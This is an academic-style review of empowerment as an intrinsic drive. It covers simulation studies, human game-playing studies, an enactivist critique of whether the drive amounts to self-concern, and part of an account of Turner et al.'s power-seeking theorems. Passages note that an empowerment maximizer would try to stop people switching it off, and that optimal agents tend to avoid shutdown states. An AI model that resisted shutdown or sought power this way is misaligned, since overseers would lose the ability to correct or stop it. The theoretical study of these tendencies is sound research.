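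To measure survival, Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations, 50 for each combination of 27 scarcity levels, eight horizons and the two assumptions. Over the full eight rounds, the two assumptions made little difference. Survival dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, where the starting food is too little to keep all three agents alive. After four rounds, the agents that expected parsimonious rivals were doing much better at higher scarcities. At 0.75, all of them were still alive, even with a horizon of one round.

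The advantage is smaller than it sounds. Three agents that eat at every opportunity finish 12 units of food in two rounds, are in need after the third and are dead after the fourth. Three that ration perfectly die in the fifth. Counting survivors after round four therefore gives three against none, although rationing adds only one round of life.

Looking further ahead did not reliably help. At a scarcity of 0.75, an agent that expected greedy rivals could score at most 1 bit with a four-round horizon, and 0 everywhere with a six-round horizon. With six rounds, it predicted that every course of action would end the same way, so it had no basis for choosing among them. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the horizon to the time an agent can hope to survive, which requires knowing or guessing that time in advance.

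The researchers did not program rationing, so the experiment shows that a general drive can produce it. But they specified how hunger works, that actions have no effect after death, and both models of the rivals, one of which already included the idea of rationing. The study tested only empowerment maximizers, and a much simpler homeostatic rule, to eat when in need and idle when satisfied, would ration perfectly from the first round.

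### An agent that rebuilds its world

Salge and colleagues tested whether the drive would lead an agent to change its surroundings. Their agent lived in a world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. It had an exact model of this world and could walk in four directions, take or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying or do nothing. These 12 actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences over 15 steps, so the program tried 1,000 random sequences from each possible next state and scored that state only by the number of different locations where the agent ended up.

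In the first experiment, three agents with the same drive but different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in a small world, three blocks by three, with earth at the bottom. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent dug out the middle and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was. The changes suited the body of the agent that made them, since an agent placed in a world that another kind had rebuilt usually had less empowerment there than the builder did.

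The agent that could not climb also shows a flaw in the empowerment measure, because its score included all the places it could reach by digging down, even though it could never have come back up. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only the states from which an agent can return.

The other two experiments used lava, which kills an agent on any adjacent block. In one, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block one step away from the stream, put it over the lava and crossed. Nobody had given it the goal of reaching the other side, and it never planned the bridge as a whole. Each step was worthwhile on its own, because carrying a block gave the agent more options than being empty-handed, and placing it gave the agent still more.

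In the last experiment, lava spread from one corner over the whole surface. The agent ignored the lava while it covered only a few places, and reacted once it cut many of the sampled action sequences short. Most often the agent put a block on top of the lava and stood on it, sometimes for the rest of the run. In other runs it dug a hole, closed it above its head and dug tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Every run started from the same position, so the variety came from the random sampling.

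No agent died in about 50 trials, though a true death rate of up to about 6 percent could still produce that result by chance. The setting also favored the agent. The lava behaved predictably and, unlike the danger in the field, took away ground long before it killed. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent with a large penalty for touching lava would also avoid it, and that a real animal would do so because of pain. They claim that such an agent would need further rewards before it built bridges and caves, whereas theirs built both with one drive. This is a reasonable point about versatility, but the study did not test a penalized agent for comparison.

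### Evolving a sensor

If evolution raises the empowerment of organisms, selecting for empowerment should at least produce sensible bodies. Klyubin and colleagues tested this on an agent in an infinite grid, where a source at the center emitted a signal that weakened with distance. The agent could stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and output which point had the strongest signal. A search program started with five random arrangements of these points, then kept and mutated the five best in each of 1,000 generations. An arrangement's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point.

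The best sensors depended on the agent's location. At the source and ten cells to one side of it, they reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 points, and indicated the agent's rough distance and direction from the source. At 20 cells away in both directions, four steps hardly change the signal's strength, and the best sensors indicated only the direction of the source. They gave 2.81 bits, or seven distinguishable readings. In a companion experiment with a fixed sensor, the search cut the agent's movements to two or three in distant places, because the sensor could not have detected the effect of more.

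Selection for empowerment can therefore adapt an agent's body to its environment. The experiment does not show that natural selection favors empowerment, because the fitness function was empowerment itself. Nothing in the simulated world could harm the agent, so the evolved sensors did not have to help it survive.

### Two pendulums and a flock

Tristan Shah and three colleagues, including Polani, extended the measure to interacting agents in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They treat each agent's actions as a signal sent to its own future readings, and the other agents' actions as interference. Each agent's best way of sending depends on what the others send, so the program adjusts the agents one after another until none can improve its own empowerment by changing alone, a condition called a Nash equilibrium.

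In the first test, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the motor at one pendulum's hinge and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually reached the top and stayed there while the tendon held the other pendulum back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If the stronger agent maximized the other's empowerment instead of its own, the weaker pendulum could reach the top with motors too weak to get it there alone.

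The second test used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbors. Without further control, they soon all headed the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily, since each agent's heading increasingly depended on the group. When each agent steered to maximize control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

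Shah and colleagues note that in earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximized the number of different views they could have of their neighbors formed aligned, cohesive flocks. The two drives are closely related, but the agents sensed different things. A researcher could therefore get either a flock or two opposing streams from much the same principle by choosing what the agents sense, which makes the principle hard to test against real birds. No agent in either test can die, so these simulations concern only how agents with this drive share or contest control.

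### Players of an alchemy game

According to the behavioral hypothesis, organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximizing empowerment. Guckelsberger and Polani cite a 2013 experiment by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people performed a manual control task. Participants became frustrated when their empowerment was low and tended to be more efficient when it was high. This fits the hypothesis, but people also get frustrated when they are failing at a task, and poor controls make failure more likely.

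Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) ran a far larger study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. They collected more than 4.6 million moves by 29,493 people who played the online game Little Alchemy 2 during a three-week period. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and clay and life make a human. Of the 259,560 possible combinations, 3,452 produce something, and there are 720 elements to find. The game has no target score. On average, players made 158 moves and found 51 elements.

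Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of other elements it can help create. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to just one, so making a human is the more empowering move. This measure only loosely approximates the original quantity, because it involves no channel or probabilities and counts combinations with every element in the game, including those the player has not found yet. It therefore ranks elements by their usefulness and does not measure how much control a player has at a given moment.

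Players tended to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment. The regression coefficient was 0.47 for people and 0.04 for simulated players who chose at random, a difference of 0.43 (t = 6.59, p < 0.001). Brändle and colleagues also found that players were more likely to continue playing when the elements from their last two attempts were more empowering (coefficient 0.41). Recent success itself made them less likely to continue (−0.31), perhaps because people like to stop after a discovery. Both results held when the researchers looked back over anywhere from one to five attempts and controlled for the number of attempts and elements so far.

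These coefficients have more than one explanation. A player who has just made a human has many easy discoveries ahead, so someone who simply enjoys finding new things would also use the human at once and keep playing. Such a player would value options only as a means to the next discovery.

A program given the game's recipes, and so able to use exact empowerment values, found more elements in 200 attempts than people did. Programs that chose at random or favored rarely used elements found fewer. People did not know the recipes, so Brändle and colleagues approximated their guesses with a neural network trained on word meanings and some of the recipes. They conclude that people favor both empowering elements and elements they have not tried much.

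The most informative result comes from a follow-up experiment, where the preference for empowering elements disappeared once the game had no recognizable meanings. Players evidently use general knowledge to judge what an object might lead to, and are unlikely to do so by accident. But this is limited evidence that they seek empowerment, because any strategy that relies on guessing which combinations will work would also suffer without those meanings.

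Later work has moved further from the original definition of empowerment. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), a study of language models in the same game, starts with a neural network's predictions, then raises an element's value when it helps create something new and lowers it slightly after a failure. The resulting value partly reflects past success. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) raises a different objection, that models based on empowerment or control often assume the explorer's picture of the world is fixed, although exploring changes it. It cites Brändle and colleagues among its examples.

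### Children, adults and programs in a survival game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to each player's own experience. They compared 26 children with an average age of nine, 24 adults and several kinds of artificial agent in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight, and they have to eat, drink and sleep. The human participants saw what the buttons did, then played for up to 20 minutes with no instructions about a goal.

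Lidayan and colleagues tabulated what had followed each action in every situation a player had been in, then used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate the one-step capacity for each situation. They treated untried actions as having random results, left out plain movement, and added up the capacities of all situations. They also calculated entropy, which measures how varied the player's situations were, and information gain, which measures how much of what happened was new.

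Players with higher entropy and higher empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Information gain showed no such relation. The correlations were significant at the 5 percent level for both children and adults, but Lidayan and colleagues do not state in the text how strong they were. Entropy rose quickly and leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily. They suggest that seeking variety may be more useful early in exploration and seeking control later.

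Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. Crafter awards an achievement for every meaningful change a player can make, so a player who collects achievements also encounters more situations in which actions have distinct results. Because the total covers all the situations met so far, it tends to grow with playing time. Sparse data inflate it further. If two disconnected buttons have each been pressed once beside a lamp that flickers at random, the lamp will differ between the two presses half the time, and the formula will then give a value of 1 bit of control. Lidayan and colleagues reduced this problem by merging similar situations, and they acknowledge that their results depend on how they merged them.

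Artificial agents can reach high total empowerment without a drive to seek it. Lidayan and colleagues trained one agent to seek novelty, one to seek varied states and one on a hand-written reward for achievements and health. The novelty seeker and the reward seeker both ended up with more empowerment than the children, though adults had more than any agent. Because no agent was trained to seek empowerment, the comparison can't show whether one trained that way would explore as people do.

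Neither game tests whether a preference for control helps people to survive. In Little Alchemy 2, players keep every element they find, so they never lose options. In Crafter, a player whose health runs out starts again in a new world with nothing. One participant said aloud while playing, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". Someone who expects to come back can treat dying as something to explore. A test of the link to survival would need a choice in which the way to more options also carries a risk of permanent loss, as the field did.

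## Whether the drive amounts to concern for oneself

An agent could always choose the safer place without its survival mattering to it. A smoke alarm that beeps when its battery runs low helps keep itself working, but nobody thinks it is worried. Whether an empowerment maximizer is different depends on what concern for oneself requires. The most detailed standard comes from enactive cognitive science, which traces minds back to the activity by which living things keep themselves going. In 2016, two empowerment researchers argued that the drive can meet this standard.

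### Values of one's own

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue that robots with bodies and sensors still pursue only the goals that somebody else gave them. One writer described a thermostat as an agent whose single concern is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke answer that the thermostat's designer imposed its goal from outside, so "concern" is only a metaphor. They don't think extra machinery would make the concern real. Another researcher described a robot with two inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think they represent hunger and thirst only to an observer.

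Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, define the problem as how to build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. Anything such an agent knows might bear on what it should do next, and it can't search through everything it knows each time it acts. They argue that organisms avoid this search because their needs already make some things stand out. They also distinguish meaning from information. Information is a statistical correlation between the states of two systems, and a correlation alone doesn't make a state mean anything to the system that is in it. Empowerment is an amount of information, so this distinction makes it harder to argue that maximizing empowerment amounts to concern for oneself.

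Froese and Ziemke find the missing ingredient in Jonas's comparison of an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo has sensors, a motor and feedback between them, but it exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism exists only as long as it stays active. Jonas held that this is why an organism is concerned with its own existence. Froese and Ziemke turn this idea into two requirements for an artificial agent with goals of its own.

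The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system must generate its own identity. A living cell does this because its metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane stops the ingredients of the metabolism from drifting apart. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such self-production autopoiesis. Varela later extended the idea beyond chemistry as organizational closure, in which a network of processes depend on one another for their existence and together mark the system off as a unit.

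The other requirement is adaptivity, which the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo defined in 2005. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When it is close enough to its viability boundary,

1. it distinguishes changes that bring it nearer to the boundary from changes that take it further away, and acts on the difference;
2. it slows or reverses the changes that bring it nearer, so that it does not reach the boundary while still moving outward.

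Froese and Ziemke require both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Constitutive autonomy alone supplies only one norm, that whatever doesn't destroy the system is fine. By that norm, a cell drifting toward poison is as well off as one drifting away from it, until it dies. Adaptivity alone doesn't explain where the boundary comes from. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had described a robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke imagine adding a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. Nothing changes for the robot if it crosses the middle, so the limit matters only to the experimenter.

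Constitutive autonomy is a very demanding requirement because designers may arrange the conditions in which an agent forms but may not build the agent itself. Artificial evolution doesn't help, since someone still has to specify the creatures it selects. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. The nearest thing they found was a simulated cell that kept rebuilding its own membrane. It drifted toward its food because the membrane broke and mended more often on the side facing away from the food. They knew of no artificial system that met both requirements, and they claimed that the two are necessary for an agent to have purposes of its own, but not that they are sufficient.

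### The argument from control to concern

Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment can do the work of both requirements. One can reconstruct their argument in five steps:

1. An agent with a precarious existence needs matter and energy from its surroundings, so it must be able to change them and perceive the change. Empowerment measures this ability. An agent with zero empowerment can't restore itself and will eventually fall apart, so zero empowerment marks its viability boundary.
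2. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also keeps its capacity to do so.
3. The process therefore refers to itself. Maturana and Varela defined a living system as one that holds its own organization constant, and an agent that maintains its empowerment does the same. It has organizational closure, and with it constitutive autonomy.
4. Above zero, empowerment comes in degrees. An agent that maximizes it can tell states that lead toward the boundary from states that lead away, and it moves toward the latter. It is therefore adaptive, without any additional mechanism.
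5. If the agent's existence is precarious, and if Froese and Ziemke are right, the importance that empowerment gives to features of the world is genuine concern.

The opening step also defines death. An agent with zero empowerment is dead in the sense that it can't recover by itself. If nobody helps, it keeps decaying until its organization is gone and nobody can revive it, which Guckelsberger and Salge call information-theoretic death. In a body that depends on many active processes, the failure of some soon causes the others to fail. But a switched-off robot may last for years before it rusts away, and anyone can switch it back on in the meantime.

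They consider this definition better than one based on a homeostatic variable such as energy, because a robot that is switched off has no empowerment even if its battery is full. This is an advantage, since a single number drops even when the robot fails in ways that nobody thought to list. The definition also implies that an empowerment maximizer would try to stop people from switching it off.

The step about adaptivity rests on an example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. The agent is either intact or dead, never injured, so its present condition gives it no warning. But the wind is more likely to blow it off at the edge, so its empowerment is lower there. Suppose the agent can step forward or back and perceives where it ends up. In the middle it is safe and has 1 bit of empowerment. At the edge, if the wind blows it off one time in five whatever it does, it has 0.8 × 1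 = 0.8 bits. It can therefore rank the two positions before it comes to any harm. Froese and Ziemke had assumed that a living system can survive some damage. Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that an agent without this tolerance can still distinguish more dangerous places from less dangerous ones.

Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that maximizing empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious, and can only help maintain an existence that is already precarious. They also assume that something has already drawn the boundary between the agent and its world. In a paper with Biehl and others two years later, both described their earlier claims as tentative.

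### Zero control without breakdown

Zero empowerment defines death only if every dead agent has zero empowerment and every agent with zero empowerment is dead. The second condition fails because dormant spores and completely paralyzed people have zero empowerment but are alive. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) give an artificial counterexample in *Active Inference*, although they were looking for a measure of agency, not a definition of death.

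An agent starts at the center of a T-shaped maze, where the two arms meet. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and either arrangement is equally likely. The agent can go left, go right, or go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right have the same predicted results, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After visiting the cue, it can choose among cheese, shock and the cue itself, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Once it enters an arm, it is trapped and every later action repeats the first result, so it has 0 bits whether it has found the cheese or the shock.

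Wilson and colleagues label the trapped agent "low agency", which seems right, but an agent that will see cheese forever hasn't broken down and isn't about to. Guckelsberger and Salge could answer that this agent has no needs, and that an agent with a metabolism would starve if it lost control. That is often true, but an agent in a trap that fed it would not starve.

The patient on a ventilator is a harder case because they have needs but can meet them only with help. Guckelsberger and Salge define death in terms of recovery without outside support, so by their definition the patient is already dead. One can define death this way, but then whether someone counts as alive no longer shows whether they are concerned for themselves. A conscious patient can dread the next day, and may have more reason than most people to worry about their survival.

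The condition "without outside support" is also hard to apply. At night, a robot that its owner switches off every evening and on every morning has zero empowerment over the next hour but plenty over the next day. To count it as dead all night, one has to exclude the owner's help from the calculation. But a spore also needs water from outside to become active again, and biologists don't count it as dead. Still, a lasting loss of control is usually fatal for an agent that has to find its own food. This narrower claim makes low empowerment a useful warning, and the bridge example requires nothing more.

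### A loop that is not a body

The self-reference in the argument is real but common. A gambler who never bets his last coin preserves his ability to go on preserving it. But the coin doesn't produce the gambler, who will still exist if he loses it. Organizational closure requires processes that produce one another, as a cell's metabolism and membrane do. In the simulations, a program supplies the agent's body, sensors and scoring rule at every step, and would keep doing so however badly the agent did, unless the programmer had added a rule that the agent can die. Empowerment may indicate whether an agent's organization is intact, as Guckelsberger and Salge say, but that doesn't make empowerment itself such an organization.

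Enactivists disagree about how serious this is. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a strict camp ties autonomy to metabolism and tends to deny that present machines can have it, while a more permissive camp accepts artificial forms of self-maintenance that don't copy biology. Kiverstein and colleagues take up a permissive proposal to look for self-sustaining patterns in behavior, since nobody has built a robot that produces itself. Habits are an example. Each cigarette makes the next one more likely, so the habit sustains itself and would fade if the smoker stopped. On this view, an agent could have norms of its own because its habits can go well or badly, even if its body was manufactured.

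Empowerment maximization doesn't have this structure as it stands. An agent that spends a thousand steps in a dead end can still move and sense as well as before, because its abilities don't depend on use. One could build an agent whose abilities faded without exercise, and the drive would then help sustain the abilities it measures. But the agent would be precarious because of the fading, which the designer would have to add separately.

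*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness, or fragility, and illustrates each with a glider. A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, a grid world in which simple rules decide which cells are live at the next step. It rebuilds its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. On an empty grid it would continue forever, but a single stray cell in its path can destroy it. It uses no fuel and has nothing one would naturally call an action. Something can therefore be fragile and keep renewing its form without having any control to lose.

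*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness as a condition that engineers have to build in separately, alongside a body and participation in conversation. It describes homeostatic agents as having a body and a precarious existence, and persistent personal assistants as having neither. This agrees with the concession that empowerment alone can't make an agent's existence precarious.

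### Keeping control and maximizing it

The argument also switches drives partway through, since constitutive autonomy is supposed to come from keeping empowerment above zero and adaptivity from maximizing it. These two drives can require opposite choices, although Guckelsberger and Salge treat the first as a special case of the second. An agent that maximizes one-step empowerment prefers the dangerous field to the safe refuge, whereas one trying to keep its empowerment above zero for as long as possible would choose the refuge.

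The same thing can happen on the bridge. If the agent at the edge could also step down onto a ledge, it would have three distinguishable results instead of two. Its empowerment there would be 0.8 × log₂ 3, or 1.27 bits, and it would prefer the edge to the safe middle. The wind would still lower the score, but the extra option would more than make up for it. Di Paolo's definition requires the system to turn away from its viability boundary, but here the maximizer would move closer to it.

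The gradient can also vanish when the agent most needs it. In the food experiment by Guckelsberger and Polani, a hungry agent with a short horizon scored both eating and starving at 0. Di Paolo's definition concerns what a system does near its boundary, so this looks like a failure of adaptivity. But the definition only requires adaptivity "in some circumstances", so the drive may still meet it in many worlds. Guckelsberger and Salge also claim that the drive exceeds the definition, because the agent regulates itself all the time and not only in emergencies. That claim doesn't hold if the drive can fail in an emergency.

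One could repair the argument by having the agent maximize the probability that its empowerment stays above zero. This drive would send the agent to the refuge and keep it in the middle of the bridge, and would fit second-order homeostasis better. But the agent would still refuse anesthesia, and it would lose its reason to prefer eight options to two, which was the original point of empowerment.

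### Who draws the boundary

Calculating empowerment requires deciding which events count as the agent's actions and which sensor readings count as its own. Suppose a person steers a robot by remote control. The robot may have several bits of empowerment if the commands count as its actions, but it scores 0 if the operator counts as part of the world, because it then has no actions of its own. In the second case, the proposed definition classifies the robot as dead even while it is driving around.

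A cell produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so nobody else has to decide where its boundary lies. Maturana and Varela made this part of their definition of autopoiesis, and Guckelsberger and Salge admit that they haven't shown that their agent meets it. They point out that the empowerment formula works for any boundary one chooses, which is convenient for a modeler but gives no reason to prefer one boundary to another.

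Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the self could consist of whatever the agent reliably controls, so it could grow to include a tool or even another agent. The idea has some merit, since a practiced driver can feel the width of the car. But it implies that a reliable light switch is more a part of a person than an arthritic knee is. It is also circular if control means empowerment, because measuring empowerment requires first deciding which actions are the agent's.

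Defenders of empowerment can fairly reply that enactivists haven't solved this problem either. Froese and Ziemke discuss EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that feed on biomass. If such a robot could feed itself indefinitely, its foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power its foraging. They suggest that this loop, not the robot, would then be the autonomous system. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to detect such a system outside chemistry. They require an identity "at some level of description", which also leaves the observer a choice.

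Organisms also change their boundaries during their lives. According to Friston's free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, organisms act to stay in the states expected of them. Kiverstein and colleagues report the objection that organisms enter new kinds of states, for example through metamorphosis or learning new skills. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, raise a related objection and conclude that the principle, as it stands, is in tension with enactive theory.

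The objection partly carries over to empowerment. The formula can be applied again after an animal has grown wings, and its values remain comparable. But it takes the actions and sensors as given at each moment, so it measures how much control the new body has and doesn't explain why the animal should grow wings. The critics also complain that the mathematics of the free energy principle assumes symmetrical influence between agent and environment. This applies less well to empowerment, which measures influence in one direction, from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

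### A formula that somebody chose

Someone decided that the agent should maximize empowerment, just as someone set the thermostat. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that the drive is still "sufficiently intrinsic" because the agent calculates the score from its own loop of action and perception, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of its sensors. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that large language models can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal and have no standards of success of their own. An empowerment maximizer can score its situation without such a signal.

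The agent's owner could still reverse the sign of the formula, and the agent would then seek out dead ends just as persistently. In a maze without dangers, it would stay in one forever, unharmed. Here, maximizing empowerment is like the rule about one side of the table, which matters only to whoever imposed it. In a world where the agent has to find food, the reversed drive would soon kill it, so the sign does matter to the agent there, but only because it can starve.

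It would be unfair to object to the drive merely because it comes from outside the agent, since no animal chose its hunger either; evolution shaped it. An enactivist cares whether the animal's own existence is at stake when it goes hungry. Guckelsberger and Salge describe a second way to obtain the drive, by designing an environment where self-maintaining agents emerge and behave as if they maximized empowerment. This would satisfy Froese and Ziemke's ban on building the agent directly, but Guckelsberger and Salge propose it as a research program and don't report an agent that emerged this way.

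### Options and what they are for

Concern for oneself includes caring about what happens, not only about how much one could make happen. In the T-shaped maze, the agent scores 0 in both arms, so its empowerment would give it no reason to choose cheese forever over shocks forever.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which allows the agent every way of acting, from actual empowerment, which counts only what it would do given its preferences. In an example they borrow from Polani, a football player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves one option. An agent that prefers cheese always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always 0. The more definite an agent's concerns are, the fewer options it treats as open, as when a parent whose child runs into the road considers only one of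 an enormous number of possible actions.

The measure also depends on what the agent already cares about. A standard version of the maze reports position, reward and context separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Going left and going right lead to different positions, so the agent can distinguish them from the start. Empowerment is therefore already at its maximum, and the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. This makes the score more sensible, but empowerment defined this way can't explain why things matter to the agent, because the definition already relies on what matters to it.

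The same difficulty affects the claim that empowerment solves the problem of relevance. Guckelsberger and Salge hold that empowerment lets an agent act appropriately within a context by ranking possible future states. But to rank them, the agent has to work out what each of its options would lead to in each state, which is close to the exhaustive search that the solution was supposed to avoid. They answer that the agent needs to understand only its own immediate loop of action and perception, and that a trained neural network can act as if it maximized empowerment without an explicit model of the world. Both answers reduce the computation needed, but neither explains which sensor readings should count.

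Empowerment's defenders could accept all this. They proposed the drive for agents without a specific goal, and Klyubin and colleagues expected more specific drives, such as hunger, to develop from it. The proposal is weaker but more plausible if empowerment guides an agent only when nothing in particular matters to it.

### Behaving like concern, being part of it, being it

Simulated empowerment maximizers behave in some ways like creatures that care about staying alive, such as by rationing food and building shelters to protect themselves from lava. *OpenLife* (2026) attributes life-like autonomy to any agent whose own activity contributes to its continued existence, and many of these agents would meet that standard. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that mainstream biology does not sharply distinguish the apparent purposes of machines from those of organisms, and treats both as purposes only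 in an "as if" sense. Someone who accepts that view may see no further question about whether these agents are concerned for themselves.

But an agent with a large penalty for touching lava would meet the same standard, so meeting it doesn't show anything special about empowerment. The maximizer's choice of the field isn't decisive evidence against concern either, since people also risk their lives for a freer life. However, people usually take that risk for the sake of something they want to do with their freedom, and the maximizer has no such goal.

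The claim that empowerment could be part of concern is easier to defend. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists conditions that could give an artificial agent a stake in what happens to it, including a drained battery, damaged sensors, loss of control and irreversible failure at a task. These would have to be integrated into the agent's control system, not merely described in text. Empowerment fits this list well. It would alert the agent to failures that the other conditions miss, such as being jammed in a corner with a full battery, and they would stop it from trading its life for a few more options. Including empowerment would also explain why control seems to matter to animals even apart from food and safety. This claim does not require zero empowerment to be death, and it leaves room for a patient who has no control but still cares what happens to them.

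The claim that the drive is concern for oneself needs much more support. Jonas attributed concern to organisms because of how they exist, not because of anything they calculate. On his view, a bacterium has concern without representing its future at all. Froese and Ziemke also treat the problem of meaning as one of being, not of knowledge. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for concern in any quantity that an agent maximizes, and replacing empowerment with a better formula wouldn't help.

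They admit in a footnote that their own position has a gap, because an organism's precarious existence doesn't logically imply that it has a point of view or that being it feels like anything. They ask readers to judge the idea by how well it makes sense of life and mind together. An opponent can therefore reject the standard, and then failing to meet it is no objection to empowerment. Guckelsberger and Salge can't reject it, because their conclusion depends on it. Their conclusion also holds only if the two requirements are sufficient for concern, while Froese and Ziemke claimed only that they are necessary.

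Almost all the evidence about agents that avoid death comes from simulations, and enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. If it couldn't, the simulated agents have no concern for themselves, whatever they maximize. A physical robot that had to keep rebuilding its own parts would escape this objection. But an enactivist would say that it had a stake in its survival because it had to rebuild itself, whether or not it maximized empowerment.

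## How empowerment relates to the theorems on power-seeking

A reward maximizer can have a reason to avoid destruction without any drive toward control. A delivery robot, for example, can't make deliveries if it is broken. Staying intact, having money and being free to act all help with many goals. Nick Bostrom and others have argued that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue such things whatever their final goals are, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Skeptics reply that this projects human ambitions onto machines.

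Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what optimal policies usually look like in a given environment when the agent's rewards are unknown.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They let a reward function R stand for a goal. The most that an agent can achieve from state s is then V*_R(s), the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from there. They average this over many reward functions and call the result POWER, in capitals:

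POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution the user chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step, so an agent that can always get 1 per step has a POWER of 1.

The simplest distribution gives each state an independent reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent in an absorbing state gets the same reward forever, which is 0.5 on average, so the state's POWER is 0.5. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, and the largest of n draws averages n/(n + 1). Each additional place to settle therefore raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

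In their main example, an agent makes an irreversible choice between shutting down, entering a room on the left and entering a room on the right. Each room has two states that the agent can move between. It can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 0.5 for shutdown, 0.58 for the left-hand room and 0.67 for the right-hand room.

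### What "most reward functions" means

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the shutdown state ever carries a reward, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove a result that doesn't depend on a particular distribution.

The proof pairs each state in the left-hand room with a counterpart on the right. Whatever the agent can do on the left, it can also do on the right with the names of the states changed. Swapping the rewards of the paired states therefore turns any reward function that makes going left strictly better into one that makes going right strictly better. Different functions stay different after the swap, so every function that favors left has its own partner that favors right. Not every function that favors right has a partner that favors left, because the right-hand room also has an option with no counterpart on the left.

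"Most" refers to a count within a family of reward functions, which contains every way of assigning the same set of numbers to the states. Suppose Pac-Man can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four.

The count gives all six orders equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others, and that they usually try to write a good one. The theorem therefore gives no probability that a real system will seek power without an assumption about where its rewards come from.

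Few realistic environments contain exact copies of this kind, so Turner and colleagues prove a further result for agents that maximize long-run average reward. For such an agent, only the cycle of states it finally settles into matters. If one set of possible cycles contains a relabeled copy of another, most reward functions lead the agent into the larger set. An absorbing state is a single cycle, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state if the agent could otherwise choose among several cycles. This is why Pac-Man should avoid the ghost under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

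A state with less POWER can be the best next step for most goals. In one small world, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3, and the second is the optimal move for two thirds of reward functions. The first offers an extra place to settle, but it is a longer route to the others.

### Agents that are not optimal

The 2019 results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds whose state the agent can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It considers any procedure that makes a choice based on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from outcome set A to outcome set B if rearranging the setting can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If n different rearrangements do this without producing duplicate settings,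 at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

The result covers very different procedures. A program that picks among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random is retargetable from death to survival, as is one that maximizes reward, but a program that always chooses death is not.

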